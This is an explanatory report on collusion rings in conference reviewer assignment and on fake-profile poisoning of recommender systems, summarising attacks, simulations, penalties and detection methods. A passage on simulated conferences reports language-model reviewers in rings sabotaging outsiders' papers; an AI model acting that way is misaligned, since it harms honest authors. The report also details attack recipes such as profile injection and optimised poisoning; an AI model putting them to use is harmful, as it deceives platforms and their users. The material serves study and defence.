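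| Original rank | Pairs tested | Reached first place | Reached top three | Reached top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| 101 | 300 | 74% | 89% | 93% |
| 501 | 100 | 60% | 76% | 83% |
| 1001 | 100 | 48% | 63% | 67% |

Most conferences assign three to six reviewers to a paper, so a place in the top five is valuable, but it does not guarantee an assignment. The researchers measured ranks without running the optimiser that assigns reviewers, and they left out bids. An honest reviewer who bid eagerly could overtake the colluder, though the colluder could bid too.

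The attack also worked when people edited the abstracts while making sure they still read naturally and described the paper. In 25 such trials, 92% of reviewers who had ranked 101st reached the top five. In 41% of cases, choosing the right past paper was enough without changing the abstract. Keeping the current list of reviewers secret gives limited protection, because results against the 2022 reviewers predicted those against the 2023 reviewers fairly well (rank correlations from 0.62 to 0.93).

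The researchers tested whether honest referees would notice the attack by asking 58 people with experience of reviewing for AI conferences to skim papers and answer questions about their abstracts, some of which came from the attack and the rest of which were paraphrases by a language model. Participants judged 24% of the manipulated abstracts inconsistent with the paper, compared with 6% of the paraphrases, a statistically significant difference, but nobody suspected cheating. Like normal referees, they did not know they were being tested on whether they would notice an attack. Participants also complained about the harmless paraphrases, which suggests that a colluder could plausibly blame inconsistencies on bad writing.

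The study tested two changes to the affinity score. *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, a shorter account of the work, reports that only 19% of reviewers who had ranked 101st reached the top five when they had to keep ten papers on their profiles. In a separate test, reviewers left their profiles unchanged, and those profiles could contain fewer than ten papers. The success rate in that test was 32% when the score used the mean and 49% when it used the maximum.

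Both changes have drawbacks. Conferences often prefer the maximum because it has matched honest reviewers to papers more accurately, so Hsieh and colleagues suggest the 75th percentile as a compromise. A ten-paper minimum would be hard to apply at a conference like ICML, which accepts reviewers with two papers, and it would prevent people who have changed fields from removing old work. The researchers also recommend some randomness in assignments. OpenReview has since introduced safeguards based on their findings, and at least one major AI conference has used them.

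### Leaked identities

Someone who learns the names of a paper's reviewers can try to bribe or threaten them without needing to influence the assignment. On 27 November 2025, the organisers of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but according to ICLR, someone had already collected and circulated the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference. The next morning, the organisers found that a user had posted public comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers.

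The organisers soon heard of possible attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers. They also found that third parties had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. Somebody reportedly may have exploited the bug as early as 11 November, so reviewers could have come under pressure for over two weeks before the organisers knew of the leak.

ICLR considered starting again with new reviewers, but decided this would create too much work and disrupt other conferences. It froze the discussion and gave each paper a new area chair, whose name the attackers would not know. It also restored every review and score to its state at the start of the discussion period, when the bug first appeared. This removed any changes made under pressure, but also honest changes reviewers had made after reading the authors' replies. The new area chairs had to work out from the written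 discussion what the outcome would have been. They had until 6 January, and could consult two colleagues on difficult cases.

In its review of the process the following March, ICLR (2026) reported that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptances was similar to that in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the response had worked. This is reassuring about the 13,763 decisions as a whole, but it cannot rule out improper influence on a small number of papers, which would barely affect the overall pattern.

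The damage depended heavily on timing. Nearly all of ACL Rolling Review's reviews were in final form when the leak occurred, and its organisers concluded that only a few very late reviews could have been influenced (*Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage*, 2025).

### Penalties announced in 2026

ICLR banned community members it found responsible for collusion, threats or harassment and rejected their papers, but did not say how many people it banned. It added that many of the cases had originated outside the community, where a conference's penalties have less effect.

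*What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, announced a policy under which collusion over one paper can lead to the rejection of every paper by any of its authors. Heads of research groups can lose all their submissions even if they knew nothing about the collusion. This gives them a strong reason to supervise their co-authors, but it risks punishing innocent people. ICML also keeps a list of offenders and may share it with other conferences and journals that ask, according to its *Peer-review Ethics*.

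NeurIPS acknowledges that a small number of reviewers have bid deceptively in past years. Its penalties for collusion include removing offenders from the reviewing system, rejecting all their papers under consideration, and reporting them to their employers. Accused people can respond, but the program chairs' decision is final because they have little time to act. NeurIPS's policy is also to exchange submission and review data with related conferences to investigate collusion, which could reveal when two people trade favours across conferences. AAAI's penalties range from rejection without review to bans of several years.

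How much these penalties deter collusion depends on the chance of being caught, but ICLR's announcement gives no figures for estimating that chance. ICML has published figures for a different offence. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers in March 2026, about 2% of its submissions, because 398 reviewers linked to them had broken its rules on the use of language models. The case shows that a conference will punish many reviewers when it has the evidence, but those reviewers had not been accused of trading favours.

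## What collusion gains, and how far assignment rules limit it

Colluding reviewers gain nothing unless at least one of them gets a partner's paper to review. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated in *When Reviews Gate Access* how likely that is and how the chance changes as a conference grows.

### The chance of meeting an ally

Suppose a paper's reviewers come from a pool of A people that includes the author. The author has m allies among the other A − 1, and software draws R reviewers from them at random. Each of the R places goes to an ally with probability m/(A − 1), so the expected number of allies on the panel, which Li and colleagues call the exposure index, is

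E = Rm / (A − 1)

The chance of getting at least one ally cannot exceed E, because a panel with two allies counts twice towards the expected number but only once towards the chance. A lower limit comes from the chance of drawing no ally at all. The first draw misses the allies with probability 1 − m/(A − 1). If it misses, the next draw comes from a slightly smaller pool that still contains all m allies, so it is a little less likely to miss. The chance that all R draws miss is therefore at most (1 − m/(A − 1))^R. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), this is at most e^(−E). Together, the two limits give

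1 − e^(−E) ≤ chance of at least one ally ≤ E

With 10,000 reviewers, four per paper and a ring of 20, each author has 19 allies, and the expected number of allies among a paper's reviewers, E, is 76/9,999, or 0.0076. The chance of getting at least one ally is about 0.8%. Doubling the pool would roughly halve that chance, so growth protects a conference that assigns papers at random.

Bidding removes this protection. Suppose the software grants each ally's bid independently with probability p, before it fills the remaining places at random. All m bids fail with probability (1 − p)^m, so

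chance of at least one ally ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^m

This formula does not depend on the size of the pool. If p is 10%, an author with 19 allies has at least an 86.5% chance of getting one, whether the conference has a thousand reviewers or a million. The table compares these calculated minimums with Li and colleagues' simulation results for a pool of 10,000.

| Ring | Assignment | Minimum chance of an ally | Ring's papers accepted because of collusion |
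|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members | Random | 0.16% | 0.055% |
| 5 members | 10% of allies' bids granted | 34.4% | 11.2% |
| 5 members | 30% of allies' bids granted | 76.0% | 29.2% |
| 20 members | Random | 0.76% | 0.243% |
| 20 members | 10% of allies' bids granted | 86.5% | 42.7% |
| 20 members | 30% of allies' bids granted | 99.9% | 71.0% |

The last column is lower because an ally's top score often makes no difference. Under random assignment, a top score from an ally changed the decision on about 31% of the papers that received one. A large ring whose bids succeed can put several allies on the same panel, which is much more effective. The simulated conference accepted 27% of papers, and many of the ring's papers would have been accepted without collusion, so 71% is close to the most that collusion could add.

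The formula for random assignment can understate the risk if A stands for the whole conference. A paper on a narrow subject needs reviewers who know that subject, and there may be only 100 of them. For a ring of 20 in an area of 100, E is 0.77 and the exact chance of getting an ally as a reviewer is 58%, even without bids. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues' results hardly changed when they enlarged the conference from 500 people to 5,000 but kept each area at 100.

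### Collusion and sabotage in a simulated conference

Li and colleagues simulated 6,660 conferences in which everyone both submits and reviews papers. In the basic version, each paper gets four reviewers from its own area, and the 27% of papers with the highest average scores are accepted. The researchers first tuned a version with only honest reviewers to resemble NeurIPS and ICLR. In that version, for example, a second committee would have changed 27% of the decisions, compared with 23% in a 2021 NeurIPS experiment. They then let reviewers collude by giving allies the top score, or sabotage rivals by scoring them two levels lower than they honestly would.

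Collusion mainly changed which papers were accepted. For every 1% of reviews that were collusive, 4.4% of the accepted list changed, compared with 0.7% for sabotage. Collusion did not change the overall correlation between scores and paper quality, whereas sabotage lowered it by 0.20.

Belonging to a ring also makes sabotage more rewarding. Getting a rival's paper rejected frees one place, but the saboteur cannot choose which rejected paper takes it. If 50 papers are equally likely to take it and one is the saboteur's, the saboteur has a 2% chance of gaining an acceptance. In a ring of five with one such paper each, the chance that a member benefits is 10%, while the saboteur's risk of being caught stays the same. Sabotage also increased, from 10% of the time to 61%, when the number of papers people could submit depended on their past scores, and the total quality of the accepted papers fell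 by 13.5% instead of 1.5%.

Larger rings did better, up to a point. With a single ring in an area of 100, members gained most when the ring had about 35 people, each getting 84% more acceptances than in an honest conference. When rings of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 competed in the same area, members of the three smallest were worse off than if nobody had colluded, because the two largest rings took acceptances that would have gone to them.

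In a further 90 simulated conferences, language models made the decisions. Each conference had fifty agents, ten of whom could belong to two rings of five, and ran for ten rounds. When the number of submissions was fixed, ring members run by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 75% of their opportunities to sabotage outsiders, compared with 12% for reviewers outside the rings. For Qwen3.7-Flash, the figures were 30% and 13%. Ring members had a reason to sabotage, because their instructions were to maximise the whole ring's acceptances. When Li and colleagues told them to count only their own papers, the rates fell to 39% for DeepSeek and 26% for Qwen, but stayed above those of the other reviewers. Membership itself therefore seems to have made these models more hostile to outsiders, but this does not show that human referees would react in the same way. In the DeepSeek conferences, unlike in the main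 simulation, sabotage raised the total quality of accepted papers by about 8%, possibly because fewer authors held their papers back.

The bounds on the chance of meeting an ally are mathematical results and do not depend on how realistic the simulation is, but the simulated harms do. Unlike real conferences, the simulated ones accept papers on average score alone. The researchers also chose the values of p themselves. They matched the model to public statistics on ordinary reviewing, which cannot be used to estimate how many people collude or how often their bids succeed.

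### Why a stranger would return the favour

These calculations assume that allies keep their promises, but strangers who met through an online advertisement have less reason to. Xing and Brian modelled this problem with game theory. Suppose two strangers have each received the other's paper to review. A favourable review is worth b to the author who gets it. Writing one takes extra effort e, because it has to withstand discussion with the other referees, and it brings a penalty s with probability d. The first reviewer's payoffs are as follows.

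| | Partner inflates the score | Partner scores honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer inflates the score | b − e − ds | −e − ds |
| Reviewer scores honestly | b | 0 |

The reviewer is better off by e + ds if they score honestly, whatever the partner does. The benefit b comes from the partner's decision about a different paper, so even a very valuable publication gives the reviewer no reason to keep the promise. Both strangers can foresee this, so neither has a reason to bid on the other's paper, reveal which submission is theirs, or advertise in the first place.

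People do advertise, however, and Xing and Brian attribute this to repetition. Major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, authors see the reviews of their own papers, and members of a recruitment group can remember who broke a promise. Let ρ be the probability that a bid leads to the assignment, and c the cost of using up a bid. In each round, a loyal partner expects to gain ρb and to pay ρ(e + ds) + c. A cheat enjoys the gain once and is then shut out. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, where δ reflects both impatience and the chance that the partnership ends, loyalty is worth (gain − cost)/(1 − δ) in total. This is at least as much as one round's gain when

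δ ≥ (e + ds)/b + c/(ρb)

Xing and Brian assume that s is 5b, c is 0.02b and δ is 0.85. Suppose also that ρ is 0.31 and the chance of detection is 10%. If writing a convincing review by hand takes effort worth 0.4b, the right-hand side is 0.96 and the partnership fails. If a language model reduces the effort to 0.08b, the right-hand side is 0.64 and the partnership survives. The conference would then have to detect more than about 8% of inflated reviews to break up a partnership that writes them by hand, and more than 14% to break up one that uses a language model. A better detector that still fell short of the threshold would catch a few more people but leave collusion profitable for the rest.

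No public source gives figures for the penalty, the burden of bidding or the value of a favourable review, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than the percentages. The argument also assumes that authors can tell whether a partner who received their paper kept the promise, which is harder in practice because reviews are normally anonymous.

### Small average gains and displaced papers

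Xing and Brian also simulated a conference with 6,000 submissions, 9,000 reviewers and three reviews per paper. Colluding in pairs raised the chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%, a gain of 3.2 percentage points. The average gain was small partly because most attempts failed. Reviewers who made a straightforward bid for their partner's paper were assigned it 31% of the time, compared with 0.3% without a bid. The gain peaked at 4.8 points for rings of four, since members of larger rings competed for the same three reviewer places on each paper. Li and colleagues reported much larger gains under bidding, from 11 to 71 points, because their authors had at least four allies, all of whom gave the highest possible score.

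The losses fell on a small number of authors. When 5% of reviewers colluded and combined the most effective tactics, 70 honest papers lost their places, or nearly 5% of the 1,500 accepted. The mean quality of accepted papers changed by only 0.002, on a scale where the standard deviation across all submissions is 1, because the displaced papers and their replacements were all close to the borderline. An organiser who checked only the programme's overall quality would not notice the collusion.

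In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar result by simulating conferences. They gave language models the profiles of 140 real researchers and had them bid on and review 100 synthetic papers. They ran each conference twice, once with honest reviewers and once with some authors colluding in rings of two or three, so that any difference came from the reviewers' behaviour. With honest bidding, 28% to 30% of the papers that a ring would later target already had a future colluder as a reviewer, because ring members worked on similar subjects. Collusive bidding raised this to between 72% and 77%.

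Colluders scored their partners' papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest referees of the same papers did. This raised the captured papers' averages by almost 0.9 points over the honest run. The conference as a whole changed much less. Of the 30 papers that an independent grader considered best, 23 were in the top 30 by review score when everyone was honest, and 22 or 23 when a fifth or half of the author-reviewers were in rings. The high capture rate depends partly on the matching rule, under which the strongest bid added four points to a match score and affinity added at most one. Zhou and colleagues also used a simple procedure that assigned reviewers to one paper at a time, instead of the optimiser that large conferences use.

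### Capping the probability of each assignment

Conferences can weaken collusion without knowing who is colluding. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, proposed limiting the probability that any given reviewer gets any given paper. The software still looks for the highest total match score under the usual limits, but x(p,r) is now the probability that reviewer r gets paper p, instead of simply 0 or 1. The organisers set a cap Q(p,r) for each pair:

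x(p,r) ≤ Q(p,r)

After finding the best probabilities, the software holds a lottery that respects them to choose the actual assignment.

Suppose there is only one paper to assign, it needs one reviewer, and the two best candidates have match scores of 0.9 and 0.7. An ordinary optimiser always picks the first. If each candidate's chance of being assigned the paper is capped at 50%, each gets it half the time and the expected score falls to 0.8. A colluder who raises their score to 1 still gets the paper only half the time. On data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, a 50% cap retained 90.8% of the best possible total match score.

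The same cap hinders reviewers who try to get assigned papers in order to give them bad reviews, and it keeps reviewers anonymous if the conference later releases its matching data. Organisers can also stop two people from the same institution from reviewing the same paper, with little loss of match quality. Applying this restriction to arbitrary pairs of reviewers is much harder computationally.

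However, a cap on each pair does not limit a ring as a whole. If each of 19 allies has a 50% chance of being assigned an author's paper, the author is almost certain to get at least one. Li and colleagues calculated that keeping this chance below 10% for a ring of 20 would require a cap of no more than 0.55% per pair, and suggested that per-pair caps could enforce this. But the probabilities for a paper with four reviewers have to add up to four. With a 0.55% cap, the lottery must include more than 700 people for every paper, and few subjects have 700 experts. For a ring of five, the cap is 2.6% and the lottery needs at least 154 people. Caps that leave reviewers well matched to papers therefore work best against pairs and very small rings.

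Randomisation also makes it harder for strangers to police each other. A colluder whose partner did not get the paper cannot tell whether the partner bid and lost or never bid at all. Partners can agree to separate after a set number of consecutive failures, but too high a limit makes cheating worthwhile, and too low a limit splits up loyal pairs who were merely unlucky. In Xing and Brian's simulation, the strongest tactics secured the target paper 67% of the time without a cap, and a limit of between three and five failures avoided both problems. A cap of 35% reduced the success rate to 31%. Loyal partners would then have needed to tolerate at least seven failures to keep the risk of a mistaken separation below one in ten, but tolerating more than five would have made cheating worthwhile. Xing and Brian therefore advise conferences to publish the cap, so that would-be colluders know that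 a missed assignment does not prove that a partner cheated. For old colleagues who have other reasons to trust each other, the cap would only reduce how often they get the papers they want.

Honest reviewers in that simulation kept 96.8% of their average affinity, a smaller loss than on the ICLR data, although the two figures measure slightly different things. Neither measures review quality. A specialised paper with only two or three suitable referees could suffer a serious loss even when the average loss is small, because a cap forces the software to give some of those referees' share to people who know less.

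Large conferences also need to assign papers quickly. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that assigned more than 20,000 papers to more than 20,000 reviewers in under 20 minutes. Like the 2020 method, it first finds probabilities and then draws an assignment. To balance match quality against panel diversity and resistance to manipulation, it penalises undesirable assignments instead of forbidding them. The penalties make the method flexible, but unlike a hard cap, they do not guarantee a limit.

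### Forbidding review cycles

Another approach is to ban the review cycles that a ring produces. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* reports tests in which ordinary matching software put at least 20% of reviewers and papers in cycles of length two, where two people review each other's papers. Adding more authors to the reviewer pool increased the number of papers in cycles, which matters for conferences that require authors to review.

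Finding an assignment free of short cycles is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. In practice, excluding cycles of up to four people lowered the total match score by less than 4% with a fast approximate method and by less than 1% with a slower exact one.

The ban did less against actual colluders. When Xing and Brian forbade cycles of length two, the success rate of colluding pairs fell only from 31% to 26%. Most pairs never completed a cycle, because only one of the two got the other's paper. That reviewer could still write a favourable report and collect the return favour at a later conference. The success rate of rings in which three or more people review in a circle barely changed, from 25.5% to 24.9%. Banning longer cycles would stop these rings from completing a cycle, but not from trading one-way favours. Honest reviewers' affinity for their assigned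 papers barely fell, so the ban on two-person cycles is worth having despite its modest effect.

### Looking for rings in the bids

Assignment rules do not identify colluders, who remain free to try again. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested whether organisers could find rings from bids and authorship alone. They used real bids from a 2021 conference on autonomous agents, with partly reconstructed authorship, and a larger set of synthetic bids on real computer science papers. They treated all the original bids as honest and looked for groups whose members had bid heavily on one another's work.

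The 2021 data already contained 1,113 pairs of authors who had bid on each other's papers, and 13 groups of six in which everyone had bid on everyone else's papers. The synthetic data contained similar groups of up to nine. If a colluding ring looks just like one of these honest groups, no method can flag it without the risk of flagging honest authors too.

The researchers then added artificial rings and ran several algorithms that search for unusually dense groups, including some designed to catch fake product reviews and fake Twitter followers. When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the best algorithm's list overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average (people on both lists as a share of people on either). Larger rings were easier to find, and one algorithm identified rings of 16 or more almost perfectly if every member bid on every other's work. Colluders who bid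 on fewer of one another's papers or formed smaller groups escaped all the algorithms, and still got a partner to review up to 30% of their papers in one dataset and 24% in the other.

*Camouflage* means hiding collusive bids among ordinary bids on similar papers. It keeps the partner's paper from standing out to detectors that look for reviewers with an odd or narrow set of interests. In Xing and Brian's simulation, partners already worked on related subjects, so a test for unusual bids found no colluding pairs even without camouflage. They also tried searching for dense groups, short cycles and poorly matched assignments. They measured each detector by its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged people who are guilty with the share of guilty people who are flagged and equals 1 for a perfect detector. With at most 5% of honest reviewers flagged, no detector scored above 0.322.

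That best score came from searching for two-person cycles among camouflaged pairs. About half of the reviewers it flagged were colluders, but it missed more than three quarters of the colluders. Camouflage made this test more effective, because the extra bids created more cycles with honest authors. Rings of three or more avoided the test, and searching for longer cycles flagged many more honest reviewers.

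The results depend on how many honest people the organisers are willing to investigate. When up to 10% of honest people could be flagged, the cycle test's score against simple pairs rose from 0.156 to 0.567, because it could then flag everyone in a two-person cycle. At a conference with 9,000 reviewers, that would put about 580 honest people under suspicion. Against the combined tactics, every detector scored below 0.23 even with a limit of 20%.

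Zhou and colleagues found the same trade-off in a conference with 18 colluders among 140 reviewers. One algorithm caught 15 of the 18 but flagged 97 people. Another, which considered only the strongest bids, flagged about four people on average, about three of them colluders. A short list might help an investigator choose where to start, but it would miss most of the ring.

### Measuring a group's effect on the outcome

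Organisers can also wait for the reviews and look for groups that changed the results in their own favour. Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, borrowed an idea from Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions, which measure a bidder's influence by working out what would have happened without that bidder. To test a group, they delete all its reviews, rank the papers again and calculate

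δ = 100 × (group's papers accepted with its reviews − group's papers accepted without them) / total accepted

If a conference accepts 859 papers, and a group's accepted papers fall from 12 to 7 when the group's reviews are removed, δ is 0.58. The program then repeats the calculation for 200 random groups of the same size to check whether a result this large could be due to chance. A second test measures how much the group lowered outsiders' scores, and a third measures how widely referees disagreed about the group's papers. Because the tests use scores, camouflaged bids do not affect them directly.

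Organisers seldom know which group to test, and a large conference has too many possible groups to try them all. Rabinovitz and colleagues first clustered 6,385 people from ICLR 2021 by research interests and institution, then added and removed individuals to increase each group's suspicion scores. Listing everyone flagged by any of the three tests caught about 80% of an artificial ring, but only about 55% of those listed were members. Requiring two tests to agree raised that share to over 90% for larger rings, but caught only about a fifth of the members. The list from any test contained about 150 people even when the ring was small, so for a ring of 30, at least four in five of those listed would be innocent.

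The method suits large rings whose members give one another top marks and their rivals poor ones. The search reliably gave a statistically significant result for such rings when they had about 30 members with the longer list, or about 120 with the shorter one. The pairs who find each other through advertisements are much smaller. The method also needs most reviews to be honest, because a ring that controls the majority determines what looks normal.

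The test data probably made honest reviewers look easier to distinguish from colluders than they are. ICLR does not reveal who reviewed which paper, so the researchers assigned reviews to people at random before adding the artificial ring. This removed any tendency of honest specialists to favour work from their own school of thought. In real data, such specialists could raise each other's chances of acceptance more than a random group would, and the test might then flag them even though they had not colluded.

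## Fake user profiles in recommender systems

An attacker can add ratings to a recommender system just by opening accounts, whereas a review ring has to get its members onto a panel of three or four referees. But many recommender systems give the most weight to users whose tastes resemble those of the person who wants a recommendation, so a fake account has to resemble real users before its ratings have much effect.

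*Collaborative filtering* predicts what one person will like from other people's ratings, clicks or purchases, and needs no information about the items themselves.

### How neighbours determine a prediction

The classic form is user-based. To predict how user u would rate item i, the system looks for people who have rated i and whose past ratings are most like u's. These people are u's neighbours, and the prediction is

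p(u,i) = r̄(u) + [Σ w(u,v) · (r(v,i) − r̄(v))] / [Σ |w(u,v)|]

where both sums run over the neighbours v. Here r̄(u) is u's mean rating over all items, r(v,i) is neighbour v's rating of the item, and w(u,v) is the similarity between the two users, usually the correlation between their ratings of items that both have rated. The formula uses each neighbour's deviation from their own mean because some people rate everything generously and others harshly.

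Suppose a user's mean rating is 3.5, and four honest neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.6, rated a film half a point below their own means. The predicted rating is 3.0. An attacker then adds two fake neighbours with the same similarity, who rate the film 1.5 points above their means. The weighted deviations add up to 4 × 0.6 × (−0.5) + 2 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.6 and the similarities to 3.6, so the prediction rises to 3.5 + 0.6/3.6, or 3.67. As with a plain average, the shift equals the attacker's share times the gap between the fake and honest deviations, but the share is now measured by weight. Here the shift is one third of 2 points, or 0.67. If the fakes had a similarity of 0.9, their share would be 43% and the prediction 3.86.

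An attack's effect depends on the share of a person's neighbours that are fake, which can be large even on a site with millions of users. Lam and Riedl predicted a person's rating of a film from the 20 most similar users who had rated it. A new or obscure film may have fewer than 20 honest raters, so a handful of fake profiles can make up much of the neighbourhood.

Item-based collaborative filtering compares items instead of users. Two films are similar if the people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. The prediction is a weighted average of the user's own ratings:

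p(u,i) = [Σ s(i,j) · r(u,j)] / [Σ s(i,j)]

where s(i,j) is the similarity between two items, and the sums run over the items most similar to i that u has rated. Suppose a user gave 2 and 3 stars to the two films most like the target, and both are equally similar to it. The prediction is 2.5. Fake accounts cannot change those two ratings, but they can rate the target and one of the user's favourite films highly together, so that the two seem alike. If a five-star favourite joins the calculation with equal weight, the prediction becomes 3.33.

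### What a fake profile contains

*Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues) describes a fake profile as a set of ratings for three kinds of item. The target item is the one the attacker wants to promote, and the profile normally gives it the highest possible rating. Selected items tie the profile to a particular audience. Filler items make the profile resemble an ordinary user's and give it enough ratings in common with real users for the system to calculate how similar they are.

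The classic attacks differ mainly in how they rate the selected and filler items, and therefore in what the attacker needs to know.

| Attack | Selected items | Filler items | Knowledge needed | Effect on user-based systems | Effect on item-based systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random ratings around the site's overall mean | The overall mean | Moderate | Slight |
| Average | None | Random ratings around each item's own mean | The mean of every item rated | Strong | Limited |
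| Bandwagon | A few very popular items, rated highly | As in the random attack | Which items are popular | Nearly as strong as the average attack | Limited |
| Segment | Items that a chosen audience likes, rated highly | Lowest rating | What that audience likes | Strong for that audience | Substantial for that audience |

Attackers can easily get much of this knowledge, because some sites display every item's mean rating and best-seller lists show what is popular. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues pointed out in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2005) that a site may limit how quickly an account can build a profile. Such a limit particularly hampers the random attack, which usually works only by rating nearly everything in the catalogue.

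Attackers with perfect knowledge could copy real users' whole profiles and add the target item, or build profiles around one person's favourite items. Mobasher and colleagues considered both attacks impractical, but useful for estimating how much damage better-informed attackers could do.

### Experiments on film ratings

In *Collaborative recommendation*, O'Mahony, Hurley and colleagues (2004) distinguished two aspects of robustness: accuracy, which is how well a system predicts ratings despite false data, and stability, which is how far an attack moves its predictions. They analysed both using several real datasets. In an early attack, the group used copied profiles to show that user-based predictions were unstable. In *Recommender Systems*, O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005) found that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the ratings.

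In 2004, Lam and Riedl compared the two kinds of collaborative filtering under the same attacks. They took 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by their research group. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users who gave top marks to 22 target films and rated every other film by the random or average method. In the table, predicted ratings are on a five-point scale, and the last two columns give the average number of target films among a user's top 40 recommendations, calculated from the percentage changes Lam and Riedl reported.

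| System | Attack | Rise in predicted rating, 25 fakes | Rise in predicted rating, 100 fakes | Target films in top 40 before | Target films in top 40 after 100 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 10.0 |
| User-based | Average | 1.03 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 11.5 |
| Item-based | Random | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| Item-based | Average | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

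The researchers looked at the top 40 because half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films. Changes in predicted ratings did not always match changes in these lists. The random attack barely changed the item-based system's predictions, but it put more target films in the top 40 than the average attack did. A random attack meant to lower the target films' rankings made them appear more often, which the researchers could not fully explain.

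The 100 fake accounts equalled only 1.3% of the number of real users, but each rated the whole catalogue, so together they added about 340,000 ratings, a third as many as all the real users combined. For 11 of the 22 target films, the fake accounts outnumbered the real users who had rated the film. In the user-based system, the average attack increased recommendations most for films with few ratings. Lam and Riedl therefore advised operators to protect new items by starting them off with ratings from a trusted source, such as professional critics. When they increased the neighbourhood size from 20 users to 500, the system became slightly easier to manipulate.

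Item-based methods were more resistant partly because nobody had yet designed an attack for them. Williams and colleagues tested the segment attack on MovieLens-100K, a public dataset of 100,000 ratings by 943 users. They aimed it at users who had given 4 or 5 stars to at least three of five horror films, including *Alien* and *Jaws*. About ten fake profiles raised these users' predicted ratings of a target film by roughly 0.6 points in the item-based system. The average increase across all users was unremarkable, but horror fans are the users who matter most to someone selling a horror film.

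In the same study, grouping users by shared interests and basing predictions on the groups instead of individual profiles gave more protection. The effect of the segment attack stopped growing once the fakes exceeded about 5% of the original number of users. By 2007 the researchers no longer considered item-based filtering safe. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), by Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, concluded from extensive simulations that user-based and item-based filtering were both highly vulnerable to specific attacks, and that hybrids, which combine recommendation methods, might be more robust.

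### Finding the fakes

Operators cannot rely on a drop in overall accuracy to reveal an attack. In Lam and Riedl's experiment, no attack raised the average prediction error by more than 0.023 points, because almost all the predictions were for films that the attack was not promoting. Detectors therefore examine the user profiles.

One clue is disagreement with other raters. Williams and colleagues measured it as

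WDA(u) = Σ |r(u,i) − mean(i)| / n(i), summed over the items u has rated

where mean(i) is the item's average rating and n(i) is the number of ratings it has. Dividing by n(i) gives more weight to disagreement over obscure items, which are the easiest to promote. Five stars for a film with a mean of 2 and only ten ratings adds 0.3 to the total, while five stars for a film with a mean of 4 and 1,000 ratings adds 0.001. An honest fan of obscure films can also score highly, so the researchers combined this measure with others that look for the structure of a segment attack. They trained a program to classify profiles using examples of such attacks, and it performed well on segment attacks it had not seen. That is an easier task than recognising a new kind of attack.

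Unusual similarity between profiles is another sign that they are fake. Profiles generated by the same method tend to agree with one another more closely than real people do, or to rate the same items at about the same time. *SemanticShield* (2025) reviews a series of detectors that look for such groups, including one that builds a network of items visited by the same users.

Principal component analysis examines all the profiles together to find a few patterns that explain most of the differences between users, such as a liking for horror or old comedies. Real profiles combine these tastes in many ways, whereas profiles generated by a simple recipe are strongly correlated with one another and can stand out. The method needs no examples of past attacks, but it depends on the fake profiles being unusually correlated.

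Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, looked for changes in items instead of unusual accounts. Matrix factorisation represents each user and each item as a short vector, and predicts a rating by combining the user's vector with the item's. A successful attack has to change the target item's vector, so their detector flags suspicious shifts in item vectors. Genuine changes in an item's audience can also shift its vector, so they also considered rating deviations and user characteristics.

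### Profiles designed by optimisation

A fixed recipe becomes predictable once defenders understand it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, describe how researchers moved from recipes to attacks that search for the most effective false data. The search contains one optimisation inside another:

choose F to maximise G(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(θ; D + F)

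D is the real data, F is the false data, and θ stands for the recommender's internal settings. L measures the recommender's errors in training, and G measures the attacker's success, such as how many real users receive the target as a recommendation. The inner step trains the recommender on D and F together. The outer step changes F to improve G, and the two steps alternate.

An outside attacker seldom knows how the real system works, so they may train a substitute and hope that an attack that works on the substitute also works on the real system. This can fail if the substitute is a poor match. Repeated training takes time, but it lets the attacker create fake profiles without following a recognisable pattern, and the attacker can include a penalty for profiles that look abnormal.

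Other researchers train a program to imitate real profiles. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind of system behind many image generators, to produce fake users step by step while controlling how strongly they promote the target. Some recommenders also use descriptive information about users or items, called side features, and a fake profile built from ratings alone may not match them. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) presents a generator that takes those features into account. Both studies report that their fake profiles promoted the target strongly and were hard to distinguish from real ones.

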